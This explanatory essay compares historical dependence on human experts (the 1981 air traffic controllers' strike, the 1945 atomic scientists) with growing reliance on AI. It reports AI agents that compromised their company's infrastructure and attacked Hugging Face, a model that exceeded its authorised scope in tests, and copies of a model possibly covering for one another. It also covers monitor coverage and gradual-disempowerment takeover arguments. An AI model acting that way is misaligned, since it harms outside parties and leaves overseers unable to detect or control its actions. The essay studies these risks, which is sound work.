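Pettit does not object to delegation in itself. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses to hand it over at once, she frustrates his wish but does not dominate him, because he set the terms and can have the key back the next day. People could give an AI system a great deal of authority on similar terms, so long as it could not refuse to give that authority back.

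## When dependence on experts gives them no power

George II had to take his ministers back in 1746 because he could not govern without them. Many other masters have needed their servants at least as much and still kept control of them. Weber used slavery as an example in his chapter on bureaucracy, which appeared in English in *From Max Weber* (1946). He argued that if being indispensable were enough to give people power, slaves should have held it wherever they did the work and free men thought work shameful. He meant this as a warning not to assume that officials are powerful because they are needed. He applied it also to workers, whose supporters sometimes expected them to gain power because the economy depended on them.

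### What stops a needed servant from taking charge

A servant the master needs can gain real authority by threatening to stop work or by making choices the master doesn't notice. Most slaves had little chance of doing either. An owner could buy another worker, and the law and armed men backed him if anyone refused an order. He could also see for himself whether his slaves had picked the cotton.

Some slaves did take power. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys abroad and trained them as cavalry, known as Mamluks. In 1250 a group of them killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Egypt needed its farm workers as much as its cavalry, but the cavalry had weapons, officers and loyalty to one another.

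Although experts are harder to replace and to check than field hands, Weber described several things that limit their power. Each official handles a narrow task and can neither start nor stop the work of the whole organization. A ministry can therefore be indispensable even though each of its officials can be replaced.

Officials also depend on their master. Weber thought that only officials with property of their own could risk losing their posts, so rulers gained power by recruiting people who had none. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he wrote that the fear of losing pay and honour ultimately binds a staff to the person in power. He also wrote that a good civil servant who thinks an order is wrong has a professional duty to object, but that if his superior insists, he must carry it out as if he agreed with it.

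### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Weber also thought that chaos would follow if officials stopped work, and that replacements would be hard to improvise. On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 air traffic controllers in the United States walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and their union wanted higher pay, a four-day week and earlier retirement.

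The law forbade federal employees to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. Officials expected at least half to do so, but only 1,260 had gone back by the end of the week, according to Magnuson's *Time* article that month, *Turbulence in the Tower*. The government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers.

Airlines still operated 65% of their scheduled flights on the first day and 83% by the Thursday, according to Magnuson. About 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike ran the towers and radar centres, with help from several hundred military controllers. The government also called on retired controllers and sped up the training of students, as one of Reagan's officials recalled on the radio station KENW (2021). Controllers had nearly halted commercial flights in 1970 by calling in sick, and the authorities had long since made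 detailed plans for a strike, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. The controllers had shown how much the country needed them, which gave the government a reason to prepare.

The FAA also reduced the workload by making airlines cancel about half their peak-hour flights at the 22 largest airports. At O'Hare in Chicago, landing planes had to stay 20 miles apart instead of the usual five. Landing slots at the 22 airports were still scarce in 1982, according to a chronology on aiREFORM. The last special restrictions had ended by the spring of 1984, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012).

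Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, published counts of fully qualified controllers in two reports, *Aviation Safety* (1986) and another in 1991.

| Date | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,200 |
| Just after the strike | 3,400 |
| September 1985 | 9,300 |
| September 1990 | 10,800 |

Before the strike, a recruit needed four to five years to qualify. The government cut this by about half, but only about half of the new recruits completed the training. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) records that by 1987 there were fewer controllers than before the strike, and they handled considerably more traffic. Weber was therefore largely right about the nine years that followed the first week of such a strike, though he was wrong about that week.

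The strike's effect on safety is harder to determine. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure, but its investigation covered only the first two months. In GAO's later survey, most controllers, supervisors and managers rated safety adequate to excellent. But the Flight Safety Foundation, which had also assessed the system soon after the strike, told GAO that the system was no longer as safe as before. GAO recommended limiting air traffic until the FAA had enough qualified staff.

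Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2012) claims that replacing the strikers cost billions more than they had asked for, but this history blog is strongly critical of Reagan and is weak evidence for so large a claim. The FAA estimated that the union's demands would cost $681 million, 17 times as much as a deal the members had already rejected. Some of the cost fell on people outside the dispute. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* warned in 1981 that the limits on flights could put the new low-fare airlines out of business, because they had few existing flights on which to base a quota.

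The controllers lost partly because the law was against them. Judges fined the union and its leaders more than $1 million a day and froze its strike fund of $3.5 million. Other American unions also gave mostly verbal support, although the one whose members serviced the jets could probably have grounded most of them. And the supervisors could do the controllers' job. In the Shapley example, a master does much better once he has even one other servant to turn to, and Reagan had about 5,000. If the supervisors had walked out too, he might have had to negotiate.

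Reagan was also willing to accept heavy losses to win, because other federal unions were watching. Passengers and airlines bore much of those losses, which presumably made it easier for him. In a GAO survey five years later, over 60% of the FAA's controllers, supervisors and staff opposed rehiring any of the strikers, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities. Many of these people owed their jobs to the dismissals. President Bill Clinton lifted the ban on rehiring in 1993, and the FAA had taken back roughly 850 strikers by 2006, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*.

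### The atomic scientists of 1945

Unlike the controllers, who made an open threat and lost, the scientists who built the atomic bomb only tried to persuade the government. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, had helped draft the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt, who had few other people to ask at the time, set up a committee to look into it.

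By 1945 Szilard was working at a laboratory in Chicago that had built the first nuclear reactor and figured out how to produce plutonium. In June a committee of seven scientists there, under the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries.

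Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. A committee that advised Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel had four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June the panel wrote that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Because the committee had made its recommendation two weeks earlier, the panel's agreement is weak evidence of how much influence even these four had.

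In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to weigh his moral responsibility even then. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

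The government had depended on these scientists completely, but by then they had delivered what it needed. The first test took place on 16 July, the day before the date on the petition. If everyone in Chicago had stopped work that week, the army could still have dropped the bombs it had. The scientists' best chance to bargain came years earlier, when most of them wanted to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project late in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and the work went on without him.

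The scientists also disagreed with one another. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, which could mean several things. The scientists knew far more than Truman about how to build the bomb, but once it worked, he needed no physics to decide whether to use it. Their expertise gave them little influence over that decision because it depended mainly on war and diplomacy.

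### Services the buyer cannot judge

Truman could see whether the bomb worked. The owner of a broken-down car can also see whether the garage has fixed it, but can't tell whether it needed the new gearbox on the bill. Economists call such services credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Petrol and wine are not credence goods, because a buyer knows what petrol is before paying for it and can judge a wine after drinking it.

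The seller of a credence good can do more work than the buyer needs, do too little, or charge for work he hasn't done. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This suggests that surgeons operate more readily on people who know less, although doctors might also avoid operations that would help them.

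Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 students to find out what keeps such sellers honest. Each customer had either a minor or a major problem, both equally likely, and didn't know which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6, and the major treatment solved either problem. The seller posted a price for each treatment. If the customer accepted, the seller learned what the problem was, then chose which treatment to give and which price to charge. A customer whose problem was solved gained 10 points minus the price. If the customer declined, both got 1.6 points. They played 16 rounds.

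The researchers then varied the rules. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, he had to charge for the treatment he actually gave. With competition, customers could choose among four sellers.

| Rules | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Major problems left unsolved | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
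| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | None | 2.12 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | None | 2.37 |
| Competition only | 73% | 13% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Competition and liability | 99% | 92% | None | 4.56 |

Without liability, customers would on average have been better off staying out of the market. Competition alone brought in more customers, but sellers still left most major problems unsolved. Letting customers track individual sellers also did little to increase overall gains.

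In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller could charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, earn 4 points either way, and have no reason to give the wrong one. But sellers posted prices with equal profits only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, so they earned more by giving the minor treatment even when the buyer needed the major one.

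Liability got customers the treatment they needed, but it did not stop sellers from overcharging. When sellers gave the minor treatment, they still charged for the major one 75% of the time. Competition then brought the average price down from 7.77 points to 5.42.

With no rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round. They were students playing for about 14 euros, so this is only a rough guide to how much professional duty would restrain a doctor or mechanic. It suggests that some experts will not exploit a client's ignorance even when they easily could, but that a client would be unwise to count on finding such an expert.

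The experiment probably overstates how well liability works outside the laboratory, because its rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. A real customer has to prove the fault to a judge. That is fairly easy when a car won't start, but much harder when a pension does badly, since that can happen even after good advice.

### When checking is easier than doing

An expert's answer can be far easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants to know which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051. Trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. If an expert says 83 and 97, they can confirm this with one multiplication, without knowing how she found the numbers or whether she is honest.

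Many useful claims are harder to check. If an expert says that a delivery route visits all 20 towns, her client can check this on a map. But if she says that no shorter route exists, he may have to do as much work as she did to be sure. Similarly, a landowner can check that her steward sold a field for the price he reported, but not that nobody would have paid more.

Chance is another obstacle. If one surgeon's operations succeed 90% of the time and another's 80%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes the records of about 200 patients for each surgeon. A hospital can do this if it keeps good records and the two surgeons treat similar patients, but a patient who has had one operation can't. The same problem arose in 1981. Crashes were rare even in a strained system, so hardly anyone could measure the safety margin, though anyone could count the flights.

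When a master can't check the work himself, he can ask another expert, as Weber's rulers did with their councils. This fails if the experts would all gain from the same answer. A car owner does better to ask a mechanic who will not get the repair job, because that mechanic earns nothing by finding more faults. But separating diagnosis from treatment can also lead to worse results. Dulleck and colleagues cite research on heart disease which found that combining the two raised costs but sometimes also gave patients better results.

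### Dependence on things without aims

A modern city depends on its power grid more than a king depended on his minister. Without electricity, the water pumps stop, shops can't take payments and food spoils. Yet the grid has no real authority over the city, because it has no preferred outcome and makes no demands that could conflict with the mayor's decisions.

Such dependence still takes choices away, even if no one intends it. A city that has wired every building can't easily decide to live without electricity, and it has to keep paying for power stations and repairs. Weber noticed that places with well-developed gas lighting and steam railways were slower to adopt electricity than places that had neither, because they had already invested so much in the old systems.

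The people who run or own the grid do have aims, and they could use the city's dependence to bargain, as the maintenance workers did in the French tobacco factories.

### What protects a master from his experts

With human experts, each of these conditions protects the master against a different danger, and each can fail. Conditions that hold for human experts may not hold for AI systems.

| Condition | What it protects against | How it can fail |
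|---|---|---|
| Other people can do the work | A threat to stop working | Replacements take years to train |
| A layperson can check the results | Bad work and hidden choices | The harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace |
| The experts' domain is narrow | Influence over the master's other decisions | Technical details settle the larger question |
| The experts need the master's law, pay or protection | Open defiance | They have money, weapons or followers of their own |
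| The experts cannot act together | A joint refusal, or agreement to mislead him | They organise, or all gain from the same answer |
| The experts feel a professional duty | Abuse of what he cannot check | Too few feel it, or it conflicts with his orders |

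## How far people already depend on AI

Companies that build AI probably depend on it more than anyone else, because they use their current models to develop the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this in 2026. With these figures, studies of ordinary users and a few cases from government, we can roughly answer the four questions about a master's control: whether he can form a view contrary to the servant's, give an order based on it, have the order carried out and cope with losing the servant.

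### What the AI companies have handed over

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. But the share of code Claude writes is not a good measure of who directs the work, because people could still decide what to build and how to design it.

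In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By this definition, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

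Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For an outside review, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data from the company over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how fast development was speeding up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. It also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most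 important parts of training. Readers largely can't check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the review.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data fit this claim, since high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text the agents produced.

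AI agents increasingly run and analyse the experiments on which people base their decisions. A research director who chooses the next project after reading only an AI agent's account of the last one still sets the priorities, but has little basis for disagreeing with the agent.

### Who still checks the work

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so an engineer is probably safer with the reviewer than without it. But if she approves a change only because the reviewer found nothing wrong, she is relying on one copy of Claude to judge another copy's work.

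Anthropic has also automated most of the search for misconduct by AI agents. In August about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that a monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

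Business Today reports that one or two records in every thousand were flagged. If that is right, this process sent roughly one record in every one to two million to people. The engineers who give the AI agents their tasks also see the results, so this process is not the only human check. But the people who look for misconduct see only what automated systems have selected, like a landowner who reads only the ledger pages her steward has marked.

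AI agents still need a good deal of help with long tasks. OpenAI found that when its agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of them. At Anthropic, staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Claude's improvement would explain the change, but so would less careful supervision.

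One of Anthropic's tests bears more directly on whether researchers can judge better than Claude. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models the record of the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model the previous November.

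Anthropic then repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher would therefore give up many of her best decisions if she always followed Claude, and keep many of her worst if she never did. To do better, she has to recognise when her own choice is good.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether human checking is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data come mainly from tests of what AI can do, which may not show whether people can still oversee AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that most other evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had cited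 in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

### Whether users notice a wrong answer

Most people who use AI know less about the work than these researchers do, and have no monitoring team. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

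In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with an AI assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

Surrender can still be sensible. If those two figures held generally, an assistant that was right more than three times in eight would make its users more accurate on average. Someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would then do well to trust it, for the same reason that Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal approves whatever her agent proposes.

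Experienced users seem to supervise AI differently from beginners. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving every action to intervening when something looked wrong, which works only if they can recognize problems.

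Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied more serious effects in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could severely distort what a user believes, values or does. For example, Claude might write a message to a user's partner, which the user then sends word for word. They found the potential for severe distortion of beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of actions in about one in 6,000.

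These rates are low, and they measure potential harm, since the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. But if a service has 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 6,000 would mean nearly 17,000 such conversations daily. Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they are still making up their own minds.

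A study of single conversations can't show whether whole societies are losing the ability to decide for themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, including the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts did not rate loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. Assuming practical safeguards, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, but only five risks more than 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%.

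That figure summarises opinion and is hard to interpret. The study counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy as equally catastrophic, so the experts may have had different outcomes in mind. They answered in late 2025, before Claude led more than a tiny share of Anthropic's research. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. So most people who depend on AI can't give orders about how companies build it.

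### Ministers and legislators

Documented uses of AI in political decisions are mostly modest. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. Rosário chose the aim, and his colleagues could have amended the bill. Councillors often pass bills that someone else has drafted, but they usually know whom to ask about the wording.

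In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI for a second opinion. This could strengthen a minister who would otherwise hear only from her officials, just as the rulers Weber described gained from having several advisers. But if her officials have consulted the same model, it may only repeat the advice they have already given her.

Albania went further, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement in September 2025. He said it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it.

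This is the reverse of drift, because Diella received the title first, while a human kept the legal responsibility. If the system comes to choose between bids, much of the real authority may belong to the officials who write its criteria and maintain it.

### Working without AI

Some experienced software developers have been reluctant to work without AI, even for an experiment. METR was measuring how much AI speeds up such developers, which required them to do some tasks without it. In February 2026 METR announced that it would redesign the study because some developers had declined to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay for taking part, which may have put some people off. The developers' reluctance shows that they preferred to use AI, but they may still have been able to work without it.

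A larger test came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They first estimated that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass the block. In a later analysis with more programmers, they found that less experienced ones produced more and better code during the first days of the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The harm from losing ChatGPT was therefore brief or uneven, but at the time it could do little more than suggest code for people to copy.

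Losing AI would probably be more disruptive now than in the past. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. One of the company's employees said in *When AI builds itself* that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two people, and trials with doctors give mixed evidence on whether using AI erodes skill.

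Organisations may also lose the human help that people would need if AI failed. At OpenAI, researchers now ask one another fewer questions on a main technical support channel. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The experts who ran the sessions still work there, so for now the company could restart the sessions fairly easily.

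### The pauses of 2026

A company can stop a particular model without giving up AI altogether, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

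These cases are good evidence that people can still command AI systems. Managers saw a reason to stop, gave the order and had it carried out, and their companies survived the consequences. The managers did not need the models' agreement, because people controlled the computers.

But in July the order came late. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For about a week, OpenAI had a working off switch but did not know it should use it. Wiener compared this kind of situation to locomotor ataxia.

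The disruption was also bearable partly because OpenAI had other models. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers had an alternative, as Reagan did when the air traffic controllers went on strike. A customer that has built its work around one supplier's model may not have one.

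Stopping one model is also much easier than slowing the whole industry. Anthropic thinks slowing AI development to gain time would probably be good, and expects it would slow down or pause if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. It argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change which company was ahead. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. At the time, METR was still studying the data from which it later concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

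## Why dependence on superintelligent AI may be harder to undo

OpenAI was able to restrict its most capable model in August 2026 because it had other models to use and its staff could still see why they should restrict it. A superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field of thought. No such system exists, so nobody can measure how people would depend on one, but we can ask whether the checks on human experts would also work on it.

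### Checks that work on human experts

Most human experts know one field. When Truman decided whether to use the atomic bomb, he could ask generals and diplomats as well as physicists. A superintelligent AI would know more than each of them about their own field. A minister who doubted its advice on tax could still ask an economist or a lawyer, but they would probably consult the same system before answering her.

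A user could run several copies of an AI and compare their answers, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. If three doctors each get one yes-or-no diagnosis in ten wrong, and their errors are independent, a patient who follows the majority gets a wrong answer less than 3% of the time. If three copies of an AI model have the same error rate but fail on the same patients, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the copies' agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that systems with the same model, data or instructions can fail together without coordinating. Copies that share an aim their users would object to might also cover for one another.

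If only AI could follow a superintelligent steward's accounts, the landowner's outside auditor would have to be AI too, and she would need a reason to trust it. A third system could check the auditor, but she would need a reason to trust that one as well, so at some point a person has to check something for herself. Some results would stay easy to check, but it may take forty years to find out whether a plan for a national pension system was good or bad.

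Human experts also retire and die, and a successor who reads the old files may find what they hid. An AI system doesn't age, but for now this matters little, because companies replace their models far more often than governments replace senior officials. If the old model did most of the work of building the new one, however, the new one may not review the old one's work independently.

Reagan could hold out against the air traffic controllers because other people knew how to do their job. If AI had done a job for two generations, there might be nobody left who knew how to do it. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, raises this problem in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), saying that if something goes wrong, "There's no human you can point to who can fix it."

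### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, apply a similar worry to whole societies. Their argument for gradual disempowerment runs roughly as follows:

1. States, markets and other large institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.
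3. If AI does the work instead, that reason goes. The deliberate acts weaken too, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs costs nobody anything.
4. Some institutions already gain by harming people, such as a firm that sells an addictive product. AI would help them do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Firms that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a culture produced mostly by AI may make those laws seem natural.
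6. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happens, or even to get what they need to live.

People can lose power over institutions without any AI system seeking power. In Emerson's terms, they lose it because the institutions stop depending on them. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight. He compared states run by AI to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for revenue. The comparison supports a tendency at most, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so its example is less reassuring for countries whose institutions are weak when AI arrives.

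*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. It roughly estimates that all humans losing power while AI does what its developers want is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's). It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. It doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long, because systems with good enough aims would help researchers improve the next ones, while systems with worse aims would pose the more familiar danger of a deliberate takeover.

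One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Leaders who refused could lose out to those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no way of dividing them is obviously right.

The two sides also disagree about culture. According to the essay, people with money would decide which culture is profitable, since they would be the customers. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what customers want, so whoever produces most of it also has some power over demand.

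Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that the argument includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. Merely expecting very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

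This is a good reason to doubt that dependence will grow smoothly. But conflict can also speed up dependence, since a government that feels threatened may adopt AI faster. The critics' point about having time to respond also depends on people noticing the problem and still being able to act on it. If the argument is right, both abilities will decline.

### The price of withdrawing

An organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point and conclude that the practical ability to reverse the delegation is what matters. They add that spare systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures can make reversal easier. Their article is conceptual and contains no measurements, but a simple calculation illustrates the problem.

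Suppose people withdraw from an AI system only if they expect to lose more by continuing than by withdrawing. Their expected loss from continuing is the size of a possible disaster times the chance they think it has of happening. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100 and they think it has a 20% chance of happening, their expected loss is 20. They would withdraw if that meant losing 5 or 15, but not if it meant losing 40.

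| Perceived chance | Expected loss | Withdrawal costs 5 | Withdrawal costs 15 | Withdrawal costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Continue |
| 5% | 5 | No difference | Continue | Continue |

If their judgement gets worse and they estimate the chance at only 5%, when it may still be 20%, a cost of 15 is already enough to stop them from leaving. Dependence can therefore trap people by making it harder to leave or by making the danger harder to see, and loss of skill does both.

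People can also miss their chance to withdraw by waiting for better evidence of danger. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm. Withdrawing today would do 5, and people see a 4% chance of disaster, so they continue. Ten years later, much stronger evidence leads them to see a 30% chance, but withdrawing would now do 40 units of harm, so they continue again. Each decision is reasonable when considered alone. To avoid the trap, they would have had to consider from the start that withdrawing would become more harmful.

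Rivalry makes it even harder for anyone to give up AI while others keep using it. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who would like to keep her workers. Her competitor installs robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she has to install robots too or close. Armies face the same pressure if the side that relies more on people is slower.

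Suppose two countries each run an AI that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 100 units. If both withdraw, each loses 15 by withdrawing but avoids an expected loss of 20, so each is better off by 5. A country that withdraws alone still loses 15 but avoids an expected loss of only 10, because its rival's AI is still running. If it loses another 30 by falling behind its rival, it ends up 35 worse off. Both countries may understand this and still keep their AIs running, unless each can verify that the other has stopped.

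A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument imagines two competing teams of humans and AI. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that keep the humans in charge. The defender predicts that the first team will win and that its humans will no longer be in power. A critic replies that loyal AI could compete just as hard and leave people to decide how to spend the gains. He argues that keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes only about 1% of the world's output.

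Much of this disagreement depends on whether making an AI loyal weakens a team once or continually. If the second team loses 10% of its strength making its AI trustworthy and then keeps pace, it stays at 90% of its rival's strength. If it instead falls behind by 1% every year, it has about 37% of its rival's strength after a century.

### Whether the master would still want to withdraw

A master may also stop wanting to end the dependence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI and skilled people change minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again.

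The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

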